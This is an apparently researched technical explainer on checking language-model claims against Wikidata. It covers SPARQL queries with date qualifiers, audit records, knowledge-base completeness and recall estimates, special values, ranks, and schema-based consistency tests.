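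It is hard to establish how current the vectors are. Wikidata's page on the project still gives September 2024 as the date of the underlying data. But *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a request in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, mentions a new build that arrived on 17 July 2026 and uses data from May 2026. The request is specific enough to suggest that the project's page is out of date, though it is not an official announcement. Even that build's data was about seven months old by December 2026. Wikimedia Deutschland advertised the project at launch as "always up to date", which fairly describes Wikidata but not the vectors.

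For checking claims, outdated vectors are a smaller problem than missing items. The vectors only help to find the entry, and the program can then fetch the current statements from Wikidata. An old vector for Merkel, for example, still leads to Q567. But the database includes only items with a Wikipedia article. Their number is about 30 million according to Wikidata's page and about 23 million according to the request, and either figure is at most a quarter of Wikidata. A newer or more obscure item can be found only through the keyword search, if at all.

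Language models can use the search through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. Wikidata's *MCP* describes tools that let a model search for items and properties, list an item's statements, and run queries. One aim is to stop models from inventing item numbers, according to the abstract of a 2025 conference talk in pretalx's *Philippe Saadé*.

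The Merkel check could fail if the model uses only the tool that lists an item's statements, because that tool leaves out qualifiers and references. Without the years, which are in the qualifiers, the model has no basis for rejecting the sentence ending in 2018. To get them, it must call another tool that returns the full details for one property. In an older description, PyPI's *Wikidata MCP*, the listing tool also returns qualifiers, so developers who rely on that description may expect the years to be there.

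The query tool returns only ten rows unless the model sets a higher limit. OpenSanctions, a database of politicians and people under sanctions, lists 16 positions for Merkel that it imported from Wikidata. A query for all her positions could therefore leave out her chancellorship.

### Choosing the property and keeping the dates

Wikidata can record the same fact in more than one place. Merkel's entry lists the chancellorship under "position held" (P39), while Germany's entry can list her under "head of government" (P6). "Occupation" (P106) would be the wrong property for this fact because it records a line of work, such as politician, not a particular office.

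If a checker handles only a few kinds of fact, people can write a table that assigns a property to each phrase. Anyone can inspect the table, but it won't cover a phrase that nobody thought of. Wikidata has more than 12,000 properties, so a checker for unrestricted text usually has to search for the right one. The Embedding Project stores two vectors for each property, one for its description and statements, and one that includes examples of its use. The examples help show which of several similar properties editors use for a given kind of fact.

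The tests by Darari and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this stage can go wrong. In a second method, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a query from a list of likely properties instead of reading the entry's statements. When given the correct entry, this method was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% for reading the statements. Most of the 16-point gap must come from choosing the wrong property or writing a faulty query.

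Darari and colleagues retrieved only plain triples, without qualifiers. This works for counting children, because the number is the value itself. Merkel's years, however, are in two qualifiers, "start time" (P580) and "end time" (P582), which the program has to request explicitly.

### Running an exact query

SPARQL, the query language for Wikidata, returns every statement that matches a pattern. The following query works for both versions of the Merkel sentence:

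```
SELECT ?statement ?start ?end ?rank WHERE {
  wd:Q567 p:P39 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P39 wd:Q4970706 .
  ?statement wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?statement pq:P580 ?start . }
  OPTIONAL { ?statement pq:P582 ?end . }
}
```

The first line names the details to return. The second finds all the positions on Merkel's entry, and the third keeps only the chancellorship. The fourth fetches the statement's rank, so the program can discard statements editors have marked as deprecated. The last two conditions fetch the start and end dates. Without "OPTIONAL", a statement with no end date would disappear from the results, and the program could never confirm that a current chancellor is in office.

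A shorter query could use the prefix "wdt:", which goes straight from an item to a value. Many published examples use it, but it skips the qualifiers.

With the dates shortened to years, as OpenSanctions shows them, the query returns this statement:

(Angela Merkel, position held, Federal Chancellor of Germany) [start time: 2005, end time: 2021].

The query omits the years from the sentence because a query for a chancellorship that ended in 2018 would return nothing, and an empty result is much harder to interpret than a statement with a different year.

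Either fixed code or a language model can write the query. Wikidata's page on the MCP notes that many models write valid SPARQL but don't understand how Wikidata organises its facts. A template is safer for common kinds of claims, because someone writes and tests the query above once and the program only fills in the item numbers.

### Reading a neighbourhood of statements instead

An exact query fails if the program chooses the wrong property, and each kind of question needs its own query template. Checking that Olaf Scholz's predecessor studied in Leipzig, for example, requires a template that goes from Scholz to Merkel and then to her education. The alternative is to retrieve many statements linked to the entities named in the claim and have a model judge whether those statements support it.

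The judge is often an entailment model, which decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The program would write out the Merkel statement as a sentence and give it to the model along with the claim. A January 2026 workshop on DataTalks.Club, led by Philippe Saadé of Wikimedia Deutschland, taught a pipeline that finds relevant Wikidata statements with a semantic search, ranks them with a language model and uses an entailment model to reach the verdict. This approach handles unusual wording well. Haskins and Adams object that developers often train entailment models on artificial examples, which can bias their judgements.

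KEA Explain instead compares a small graph of the claims in the model's text with a small graph of facts. The facts are Wikidata statements that connect the linked items, plus facts that a language model extracts from Wikidata and Wikipedia descriptions. For each claim, the program selects the most similar fact and treats labels with similar meanings as the same. It then scores the similarity of the two graphs from 0 to 1. In a test on biographies written by GPT-3, text that scored below 0.3 counted as hallucinated.

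A single score is a poor way to check a year, because it would depend partly on whether the program treated "2018" and "2021" as similar labels, and a reader cannot tell that from the score. KEA Explain also produces an explanation by looking for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third. This works for capitals, since a country usually has only one. But the program could present Merkel's leadership of the CDU from 2000 to 2018 as contradicting her chancellorship, even though she held both positions at once.

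*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that explores the graph step by step. It starts with the items that a keyword search finds for the names in a claim. It retrieves the relationships leading to and from those items, GPT-4o keeps the few that seem most relevant, and the process repeats from the new items. For Merkel, GPT-4o might discard her birthplace and awards but keep her positions. Such a search could also get from Scholz to Merkel to Leipzig without a special template.

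If GPT-4o judges the evidence insufficient, it can expand the graph or search the web. It then gives the verdict itself. The web search helps where Wikidata has gaps, but the only possible verdicts are "supported" and "refuted", so the system cannot report that a claim remains unsettled. Gong and colleagues also define their graph as plain triples, which leaves no obvious place for Merkel's years.

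### Comparing the values

With an exact query, the comparison can be a few lines of code. For the true sentence, both years match and the verdict is "supported". For the false one, the start year matches but the end year is 2021 instead of 2018, so the verdict is "refuted".

The refutation needs some justification because "position held" is not a functional property. Merkel has held many positions, and some people have held the same one twice. But the start years match, so the program can reasonably treat the sentence and the statement as describing the same term, which can't end in two different years.

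This rule can still go wrong. The claim that Merkel was a member of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, from 1990 to 2021 is true, but OpenSanctions lists her membership in eight statements, one for each term from 1990–1994 to 2017–2021. A program that looked for one statement with both years would find none. If it compared the claim with only the first term, which also starts in 1990, it would wrongly refute the claim. The program has to join consecutive terms before comparing them with the claim.

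Dates also come in different levels of detail. If editors have recorded only the year 2005, Wikidata's query service still returns a full date, usually 1 January 2005, and keeps the level of detail in a separate field. The program should therefore compare dates only to the level of detail that the sentence and Wikidata share. The sentence about Merkel gives only years, so the exact day is irrelevant.

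### What the audit record should contain

The record should allow someone who has never seen the system to repeat the check. For the sentence with the wrong year, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | "Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2018" |
| Extracted claim | (Angela Merkel, was, chancellor of Germany) [from: 2005, to: 2018] |
| Links | Angela Merkel: Q567; chancellor of Germany: Q4970706; other candidates and their scores |
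| Property and qualifiers | Position held (P39); start time (P580); end time (P582) |
| Snapshot | Wikidata, 1 November 2025 |
| Query | The full text of the query |
| Returned statement | Statement ID, value, start 2005, end 2021, rank |
| Version of the entry | Revision number of Q567 in the snapshot |
| References | The sources listed under the statement, or "none" |
| Comparison rule | Compare years only; both must match |
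| Verdict | Refuted, because the end year is 2021 |
| Software | Versions of the programs and models, with any prompts |

The snapshot date is only an example. Wikidata's public query service uses live data, so a team has to load the snapshot into its own database to query it.

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows that such records are possible on a large scale. The dataset connects Wikidata statements to passages in Wikipedia, using copies of both dated 1 November 2025. It contains 1.7 billion statements and about 3 billion pointers to sentences, table cells and information boxes in 316 language editions. Each record keeps the original statement, page and revision numbers. In a test with one million records, the pointers led back to exactly the right place 99.6% of the time.

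The main benefit for a checker is that a person can read a sentence about Merkel's chancellorship beside the statement. Fixed rules match statements to passages, and a human audit of 4,200 matches found that about 92% were correct. Precision was 97% where the passage linked to the value's own Wikipedia page and 81% for the weakest kind of match. The rules also missed an estimated 24% of the passages they should have found, and facts involving dates were among the hardest. A matching passage may not be independent evidence, because an editor may have copied the fact from Wikipedia to Wikidata or the other way round.

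Shen and colleagues' program also treats two dates with different levels of detail as the same fact only if a written policy allows it, and it records the reason each time. A checker could likewise follow a written policy for inexact matches and put the reason for accepting each one in its audit record.

### How mistakes show up in the output

Most mistakes produce no error message. The table below gives an example for each step of the Merkel check.

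| Step | Mistake | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model leaves out the years | Both sentences come back as "supported" |
| Linking | The search returns a film about Merkel | "Not settled", or "refuted" if the program treats an empty result as a no |
| Property | The program looks under "occupation" | "Refuted", because "politician" differs from "chancellor" |
| Dates | The program uses the years of her CDU leadership, 2000 to 2018 | The true sentence comes back as "refuted" |
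| Query | The results stop after ten of her 16 positions | "Not settled", although Wikidata has the answer |
| Comparison | The program compares "2005" with "22 November 2005" as text | The true sentence comes back as "refuted" |
| Record | The program doesn't save the snapshot date | A normal verdict that nobody can reliably repeat |

A false "supported" verdict is worse than a false "refuted" one, because a refuted claim gives people a reason to look at the evidence, while they are unlikely to recheck a claim that has passed. To catch false "supported" verdicts, a team has to inspect a random sample of supported claims as well as the flagged ones.

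### Where the opacity comes back

Using a language model within the check brings back some of the opacity that the knowledge base was supposed to remove, and how much depends on what the model does. A model that links names to Wikidata items produces an item number, which a person can check without knowing how the model chose it. For example, Wikidata describes Q567 as "chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021", so a reader can confirm the link in seconds.

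When a model judges the evidence, the only way to check its verdict is to read the evidence and judge it again. An explanation from the model may help, but it can be wrong too. In a rating of 20 explanations from KEA Explain, the average score on a five-point scale was 4.85 for the most serious errors and 3.15 for the mildest. The sample was small, and the explanations concerned summaries of news articles. Still, one wrong year in an otherwise correct sentence is a mild error, the kind for which the explanations scored lowest.

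The system by Gong and colleagues is even harder to audit. GPT-4o determines which relationships to keep, when to stop searching, which web passages to rely on, and the verdict. To reconstruct a verdict, an auditor would need the prompts, the discarded relationships and copies of the web pages. Repeating the run would also require access to the same version of GPT-4o.

If a model puts the wrong item or property into a SPARQL query, the query returns real data that doesn't answer the intended question. Wikidata's MCP page lists a plugin advertised as having "no hallucination" because its answers come from SPARQL queries, but the same error can occur there.

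A sensible compromise is to let a model extract claims and suggest links, then have ordinary code fill in a tested query template and compare the values. A judging model can handle the claims that no template fits. The output should mark those verdicts so that readers know they depend on a model's opinion and can't be checked by running a query.

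## What a missing or conflicting entry shows

Suppose a chatbot writes that Marie Curie was a French citizen, and a program looks her up in a knowledge base and finds no French citizenship. The claim may be false, or it may be true but missing from the knowledge base. The program may also have opened the wrong entry or searched under the wrong property. All of these produce the same empty result, which, unlike a returned statement, has no source for the reader to open.

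Gaps are common, even for facts that must exist. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2016 Wikidata gave a father for only 2% of the people in it. Yet users of path-based checkers routinely treat a missing path as evidence that a claim is false, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking. Language models can make the same mistake. In *LLMPEDIA*, the prompt for the judging model includes a hard rule, with three worked examples, that evidence which never mentions a claim cannot refute it. The paper warns that without this rule, a naive judging model would overstate the share of false claims.

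### Three ways to read a gap

To define a gap exactly, Razniewski and colleagues compare a knowledge base K with an imaginary ideal base Kⁱ that contains every true statement in its field. They then pick out a group of statements, such as (Marie Curie, won award, \*), where the asterisk stands for any value. If σ(K) is the set of statements in K that fit this pattern, K is complete for the pattern when

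σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

and its recall is

recall = |σ(K)| ÷ |σ(Kⁱ)|,

where the bars mean "the number of". Their example base lists two of Curie's 37 awards, a recall of 5.4%, and one of her three citizenships, a recall of 33%. The definitions need an ideal list to exist at least in principle, which isn't true of every property. Playing the violin was one of Einstein's hobbies, but nobody can say whether eating chocolate was another.

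The closed-world assumption makes every missing statement false, and the open-world assumption leaves every missing statement unknown. Partial completeness is a compromise. If the base has at least one value of a property for a subject, a program assumes that it has them all. If it has none, the program assumes nothing. Here is how the three rules handle claims about Curie:

| Claim | In reality | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness |
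|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Polish citizen | True | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She was an Australian citizen | False | Refuted | Not settled | Refuted |
| She was a French citizen | True | **Refuted** | Not settled | **Refuted** |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | True | **Refuted** | Not settled | **Refuted** |
| She had a daughter, Irène | True | **Refuted** | Not settled | Not settled |

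The verdicts in bold are wrong. The open-world assumption leads to no wrong verdicts here, but under it no claim can be refuted without extra knowledge, such as which properties are functional. Partial completeness avoids the mistake about Irène because the example base lists no children. It gives the wrong verdict on the French citizenship and the chemistry prize because the base lists another citizenship and other awards.

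How often partial completeness fails depends on the property. Galárraga and colleagues tested it on a copy of Wikidata from December 2015. For most properties, they showed crowd workers the Wikidata values for each of 200 subjects, along with four web pages, and asked them to look for more. Where Wikidata had at least one value, its list was complete 95% of the time for citizenship, 88% for spouses, 80% for places people had graduated from, 57% for brothers and 15% for children.

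The last two figures probably rest on only a few people, since few entries listed any brothers or children. All of the figures are also old, and checking four web pages won't find every missing value. But their order makes sense, because most people have one citizenship, so a list with one is usually complete. Parents often have several children, and editors may add only the famous one. The rule also reached 100% for birthplaces, but that is true by definition because a person has only one.

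Other signals can help show whether an empty entry is correct or incomplete. If a person belongs to the class of living people, an empty date of death is correct. If someone has a date of death but no place of death, the entry must be incomplete. Galárraga and colleagues had a program learn such rules from examples, and it did very well on birthplaces and film directors but poorly on spouses. A subject's fame was a weak signal of whether family facts were complete. Even among the 5% of entries with the most statements, the list of children was complete only about a quarter of the time.

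A more cautious approach, called the local closed-world assumption, is to declare in advance which properties are complete and treat a missing entry as false only for those. Ordinary code can apply this rule without error, but language models often can't. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta short sets of facts and told them which rule to apply to missing ones. One set records that a piece of software passed its tests but contains nothing about whether anyone approved it for release. The right answer is "unknown" if the approval records are incomplete and "false" if they are complete.

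The researchers changed only the rule and counted a case as correct if a model gave the right answer under all three rules. On the cases where the rule mattered, scores ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 96% of all questions correctly, but only 57% of those where a locally complete list should have led it to answer "false". It mostly answered "unknown" instead, which would reduce a fact-checker's coverage. The two weakest models also made the opposite error, answering "false" where the records were incomplete, which would produce false refutations. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may do better, but a few lines of code can do this step, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

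### What an empty result is worth

A missing entry is some evidence that a claim is false, and the strength of that evidence depends on the knowledge base's recall. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about citizenship, of which 20 are false. If the knowledge base contains no false statements, all 20 will be missing from it. With a recall of 0.5, half of the 80 true claims will be missing too, so 20 of the 60 missing claims are false, or 33%. With a recall of 0.95, only four true claims will be missing, so 20 of the 24 missing claims are false, or 83%.

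In general, if a share p of the claims is false and the base has recall r for the property,

probability that a missing claim is false = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

The numerator of the fraction is the share of claims that are false and therefore missing. The denominator is that share plus the share of claims that are true but missing.

| Recall of the base | 5% of claims false | 20% of claims false | 40% of claims false |
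|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 21% | 56% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 51% | 83% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 96% | 99% |

A claim's absence from the knowledge base is weaker evidence that the claim is false when the model is more accurate. If only 5% of the model's claims are false, a missing claim is about as likely to be true as false, even when the base contains 95% of the facts. To be 90% sure that a missing claim is false, a checker needs a recall of about 97% when 20% of claims are false, and 99.4% when 5% are.

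Among other things, the formula assumes that the base contains no false entries, which is never quite true of a large base. It also assumes that the model's true claims are as likely to be in the base as any other true facts. They are probably more likely to be there, because models' claims and editors' entries both tend to cover well-known facts. If so, an empty result is stronger evidence than the formula implies.

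Both p and r also have to describe the same kind of claim. Figures for famous scientists don't apply to village mayors, because a model may make more mistakes about the mayors and Wikidata has less information on them.

The assumption most likely to cause errors is that the program finds the right entry. If it opens the wrong one, a true claim appears to be missing even though the base contains it. In the tests by Darari and colleagues, roughly one question in five failed because the program had the wrong entry or none. At that rate, a recall of 0.95 is effectively 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If 20% of claims are false, the probability that a missing claim is false then falls from 83% to 51%. A team can often make an empty result more informative with less work by improving how the program matches claims to entries than by adding facts to the base.

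### Estimating recall

The formula needs a value for r, but no published table lists one for each Wikidata property, so a team has to make its own estimates. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that researchers still have a limited understanding of the form, scale and causes of Wikidata's gaps.

The most direct way to measure an entry's recall is to find a stated count. If a biography reports that Curie won 37 awards and the base lists two, the recall is 2 ÷ 37. Wikidata contains some counts, such as the number of episodes in a series, and others appear in text. Razniewski and colleagues describe a project that used 30 hand-written patterns to find statements like "she had two children". It extracted counts for 86,200 people in Wikidata with a precision above 90%. Only 2.65% of those people had a complete list of children. But counts are scarce for many other properties,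 and a program must not treat "brought her two daughters to school" as proof that there were no more.

Another method compares two samples. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a pond. If they mark seven fish, put them back and find marks on 40% of the next day's catch, then seven is about 40% of the total, so the pond has about 17 or 18 fish. Similarly, a team can draw 200 facts about citizenship from a printed biographical dictionary and count how many are in Wikidata. If 150 are, Wikidata's recall is about 75%. The dictionary has to be independent of Wikidata, because the estimate will be too high if Wikidata's editors copied facts from the dictionary.

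When no second source exists, Wikidata's own edits can serve as the sample. The Good–Turing estimator treats each edit as a fresh observation of the world and estimates the real number of things in a class as

N = D ÷ (1 − f₁ ÷ n),

where D is the number already in the base, n is the number that editors touched in some period, and f₁ is the number they touched exactly once. If a class has 900 items and editors touched 300 of them, 30 only once, the estimate is 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000, so the recall is 90%. In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this kind came close to the true total for five of eight classes. They can go wrong when one contributor adds a long list in one go, since each new item then counts as seen only once. They also estimate missing items, such as mountains or paintings, and not missing statements about an item.

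A third method compares an entry with similar ones. Recoin, a tool for Wikidata editors, compares a capital city with other capitals and a physicist with other physicists. *SQuIREL* (2026) explains that Recoin finds the five most common properties that the entry lacks, averages how often similar entries have them, and subtracts that average from 100%. If similar entries have those five properties 40% of the time on average, the score is 60%. A checker can use this comparison to tell when an empty field is probably a gap. For example, 82% of capitals have a population figure, so an entry for a capital without one is almost certainly incomplete. But Recoin only checks whether a property has any value, so an entry with one of Curie's 37 awards would score the same as an entry with all of them. An entry can also score well because similar entries are just as incomplete.

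For an existing base, Razniewski and colleagues recommend trying counts within the base first, then counts in text such as Wikipedia, then comparisons between entries. They recommend statistical estimators only as a last resort, because they are the least reliable. The hand-drawn sample from an independent source is probably worth a fact-checker's time in any case, because it measures the recall of statements directly and an afternoon is enough for one property.

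### "No value" and "unknown value"

Angela Merkel's Wikidata entry has the special value "no value" for children, so a checker can refute a claim that she has a daughter. Such statements are rare. Razniewski and colleagues counted 20,600 of them when Wikidata had about 1.2 billion statements.

A count can also show that a list is complete. If a knowledge base gives Curie's number of children as two and lists both, any third child in a model's answer is an error. A checker that looks up "number of children" alongside "child" can therefore refute claims that it would otherwise have to leave undecided.

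The tool Wikinegata goes further and infers what is false. Many physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won a Nobel Prize, but his entry lists only other awards, so the tool infers that he never won one. It offers more than 600 million such statements on half a million Wikidata entries. However, the method relies on partial completeness and has the same weakness. Crowd workers judged 81% of its inferences correct, and 91% of those from a later version that also used dates. That error rate is too high for a verdict of "refuted", though it may be tolerable in training data. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embeddings through Contrastive Learning with Negative Statements* (2025), for example, used 453,325 inferred negatives to help a program predict missing links. Inferred negatives can also become outdated. The one stating that Leonardo DiCaprio had never won an Oscar became false in 2016.

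"Unknown value" means that a value exists but nobody knows it, which is almost the opposite of "no value". Wikidata's guidance gives Shakespeare's date of birth as an example. If a model gives an exact date, the entry shows that the answer is more confident than the evidence allows, but it doesn't prove the date wrong. According to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the software stores an unknown value as a blank node, a placeholder that indicates only that a value exists. A poorly written program could treat the placeholder as a different date and return "refuted".

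Editors sometimes confuse "no value" with "unknown value". *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, a study by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues of how editors record doubt, reports that the entry for the anonymous eighteenth-century book *Les amours de Cartouche* had "no value" for the author, as if nobody had written it. In the paper's open review, a reviewer found that the study's own code seemed to count "no value" where the text described "unknown value". A checker should use "no value" to refute a claim only where the absence makes sense, as it does for children but not for authors or birthplaces.

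### When two values differ

A different value generally refutes a claim only if the property is functional, meaning that each subject has at most one value. Galárraga and colleagues measure how close a property is to being functional by dividing the number of subjects that have a value by the number of subject–value pairs. A functional property scores 1. If 1,000 people have 1,050 citizenships between them, citizenship scores about 0.95.

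Relying on this number alone is risky because gaps in the data push it upwards. If editors recorded only one citizenship for each person, citizenship would look perfectly functional. People should decide which properties are functional, and they can start from those that should have a single value under Wikidata's own rules, such as an element's atomic number. Limits other than one also work. For example, if an entry already lists both of a person's biological parents, a claim that names someone else conflicts with it.

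Two different values can be compatible even for a functional property. Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw, which was then part of the Russian Empire. A sentence that gives the Russian Empire as her birthplace is therefore true, but a program that only compares item numbers would reject it. The program has to check whether one place contained the other when she was born.

Wikidata records the precision of a date as a code. According to Wikimedia's *JSON* page, the code is 11 for a day, 10 for a month, 9 for a year, 8 for a decade and 7 for a century. A checker that ignores the code can get the year wrong, because a date known only to the year 1952 has zeros for the month and day, and some software converts that to 31 December 1951.

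Two correct records of an old date can also differ. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 in the Julian calendar that England then used, or 4 January 1643 in the modern calendar. Wikidata's data in JSON format records which calendar applies, while the RDF version that SPARQL queries use follows the modern calendar. The two formats also number BCE years differently. The year of Julius Caesar's death, 44 BCE, is −0044 in JSON and −0043 in RDF, so a program that mixes the formats will be one year off.

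A quantity in a claim can differ slightly from the value in the knowledge base and still be correct. Wikidata may give an area as 10.38 square kilometres, with bounds of 10.375 and 10.385, and a model that writes "about 10 square kilometres" is correct. The bounds are optional, and without them the uncertainty is unknown. A reasonable rule is to convert both values to the same unit, then round the one in the knowledge base to the precision of the claim.

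### Ranks and disputed facts

A program can use rank to resolve some conflicts, but it can easily misread it. A simple query that returns only the preferred population figure misses older figures that are correct for their year. The simplified "truthy" export that Wikimedia's *RDF binding* describes also leaves them out.

Including every normal statement creates the opposite problem. Art historians once attributed the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* to Raphael and now credit Gianfrancesco Penni. In the records that Di Pasquale and colleagues examined, Penni has the preferred rank, but Raphael still has the normal rank, not the deprecated one, so a checker that accepts any normal statement would support the outdated attribution. Dates usually show whether a normal statement can support a claim. If the statement has a qualifier that limits it to a certain time, it can support a claim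 about that time. If it has no such qualifier and a preferred statement conflicts with it, the checker should leave the claim open.

Deprecated statements can be evidence against a claim. The entry for a print by Albrecht Dürer includes 1504 as a deprecated date of creation, so a model that gives that year is repeating a known error. But editors have recorded 384 different reasons for deprecating statements, and a checker should refute a claim only if the reason shows that the value itself is wrong.

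Doubt may also appear in a qualifier. Wikidata lists Giacomo Balla's painting *Abstract Speed + Sound* as part of a triptych, with the qualifier "possibly". The statement has normal rank, so a simple query returns it as plain fact. Most qualifiers of this kind use one of two properties, "nature of statement", which has 96 recommended values, and "sourcing circumstances", which has 83. Some values overlap, such as "allegation" and "allegedly". A checker needs its own list of the values that express doubt, since others, such as "often", do not.

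Most disputes never reach Wikidata. Di Pasquale and colleagues found signs of a debated attribution for only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata, compared with 8.5% in the image catalogue of the RKD, a Dutch art-history institute. Some difference is expected, because the RKD deliberately collects rejected attributions and its catalogue covers different works. Still, a twentyfold gap suggests that a Wikidata entry with no sign of a dispute is weak evidence that experts agree.

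### From result to verdict

Belardinelli and colleagues label each test case by looking first for a match, then for an explicit negative, and only then applying a rule about missing facts. The table below follows the same order and adds the complications of a real knowledge base. It never labels a claim "refuted" merely because the fact is missing from the base. Instead, the absence formula can determine which of those claims a person should check first.

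| Result of the lookup | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No entry for the subject, or an uncertain link | Two people with the same name | Not settled |
| A match that fits the claim's dates, with no sign of doubt and no better-ranked rival | Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| A normal-rank match limited to the claim's date, beside a preferred newer value | A city's population in 2011 | Supported |
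| A normal-rank match with no dates, beside a preferred rival | Raphael painted *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* | Not settled |
| A match for a functional property, beside an equally ranked rival | An entry with two birth years | Not settled |
| A match with a qualifier such as "possibly" or "disputed" | Balla's painting belongs to a triptych | Not settled, unless the claim expresses the same doubt |
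| A match only with a deprecated statement | Dürer made the print in 1504 | Refuted if the reason shows that the value is wrong; otherwise not settled |
| "No value", where an absence makes sense | Merkel has a daughter | Refuted |
| "Unknown value" | An exact birth date for Shakespeare | Not settled, with a note that the date is unknown |
| A less precise value that agrees as far as it goes | The claim gives a day and the base only the year | Not settled, with a note that the year matches |
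| An incompatible value for a functional property | Curie was born in Berlin | Refuted |
| Other values only, in a list known to be complete | Curie had a third child | Refuted |
| Other values only, in a list that may be incomplete | Curie was a French citizen | Not settled |
| No value of any kind | An entry with no children listed | Not settled |

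## Checking a model's claims against each other

Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of a bridge engineer called Clara Weiss (an invented example), and Wikidata has no entry for her, so looking her up cannot confirm or refute anything the chatbot wrote. But a knowledge base also has a schema, a set of rules that specify whether a relation runs both ways, how many values a property can have, and what kinds of things it can connect. These rules still apply to Clara, so a program can use them to test whether the chatbot's claims about her are consistent with each other.

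### Testing one biography

An extractor returns five triples from the biography:

- (Clara Weiss, date of birth, 1902)
- (Clara Weiss, mother, Helene Weiss)
- (Helene Weiss, date of birth, 1911)
- (Clara Weiss, spouse, Otto Brandt)
- (Clara Weiss, employer, Linz)

"Spouse" is a symmetric property, so if Clara is married to Otto, Otto is married to Clara. The biography states the marriage in only one direction, which is an omission, not an error. The program can add (Otto Brandt, spouse, Clara Weiss) itself and compare it with the rest of the text. If a later paragraph calls Otto a lifelong bachelor, the claims contradict each other. If that paragraph instead names a different wife, the claims conflict only if the marriages overlap.

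"Mother" and "child" are inverses because they describe the same relation from opposite ends. If the text had called Clara "Helene's daughter", the extractor might have returned (Helene Weiss, child, Clara Weiss), and the inverse rule would have led to the same test. A mother has to be older than her child, but Helene's birth date is nine years after Clara's, so at least one of the three claims must be false. The model may have got either date wrong, or Helene may have been Clara's stepmother.

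A functional property such as date of birth allows an even simpler test, because a second birth year for Clara anywhere in the text would contradict the first.

The last triple breaks a rule about types. An employer should be an organisation or a person, and Linz is a city. The program can look up what Linz is because Linz has an entry, even though Clara doesn't. But the sentence may be using "Linz" loosely to mean the city government, which could well employ a bridge engineer.

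Wikidata publishes rules, called constraints, on its property pages, and a team can add its own. The rules should not conflict with each other. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) describes using HermiT, a program that reasons over formal rules, to catch such conflicts. HermiT would reject a schema in which every trip has at least one day but a trip can have zero days.

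### Broken rules that are not errors

The Linz example is weaker evidence of a mistake than the two birth dates. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) calls the stronger kind of evidence a contradiction and the weaker kind a mismatch. The difference comes from how OWL, the standard language for ontologies (formal schemas), treats rules. Suppose a rule states that anything with a birth date is a person, and the data include a birth date for Dublin. OWL software infers that Dublin is a person instead of reporting an error. There is a contradiction only if another rule states that no city is a person. Without such a rule, a checker that flags the birth date has found a mismatch, and the fault may be in the schema.

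One study tested AI agents that answer questions by writing queries, with a program checking whether each query fits the ontology. The paper illustrates the check with invented examples. If an agent looks up Dublin's "birth date" to find out when it was founded, the check catches the mistake. If the agent correctly looks up Dublin's population but the ontology doesn't list that property, the check raises a false alarm. If the agent answers "Who founded Dublin?" with a list of people born there, the check misses the error, because people can be born in cities.

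The main test used UniProt, a database of proteins. The ontology that UniProt's own experts publish wrongly flagged more correct answers than one derived automatically from the data or one that a language model wrote from a summary of the data. On real agents' answers, its flags were only marginally more precise than flags placed at random. These results may not carry over to biographies, since the test covered proteins and checked queries instead of sentences. Still, they are a good reason not to apply every rule in a published schema and trust the output. For comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues point to Google, where code-review tools must keep false alarms below 10% so that programmers keep trusting them.

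Type rules can also flag quirks of the pipeline. In GPTKB v1.5, the version drawn from GPT-4.1, the value of the property "children" is sometimes a name and sometimes a number. Both can be correct. The audit by Ghosh and colleagues also found over 4,000 family triples that connect a fictional character to a real person. For example, the Alexander Hamilton of the stage show is married to the historical Eliza Hamilton, because the program that collected the triples had switched to the more famous namesake.

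### Marriages with only one spouse

Omissions like the one in Clara's biography are very common in GPTKB. Ghosh and colleagues examined its 20 most frequent symmetric relations. "Sibling" was the most complete, but only 23% of its statements also appeared in the other direction. For "spouse", the figure was 16%.

Some of this gap could come from how the researchers collected the triples. GPT-4.1 gave about 16 triples per subject on average, so it may have left out marriages that it could have given if asked. To test this, the researchers picked 100 spouse statements that had no counterpart and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing one. It gave the right name in 9 cases, no name in 13 and a made-up answer in 78.

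If the same 9% applied to every missing counterpart, asking again would raise the share of two-way spouse statements from 16% to about 24% (16 + 0.09 × 84). With a sample of only 100, the result could be anywhere from about 20% to 30%, but incomplete collection would still explain only a small part of the gap. Some of the 78 failures may have occurred because the original spouse statement was wrong, since about a quarter of GPT-4.1's triples were not judged true.

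The audit's test doesn't quite support its conclusion that GPT-4.1 cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, because the model had to recall a name. An auditor could test understanding by telling the model that Clara is married to Otto and asking whether Otto is married to Clara.

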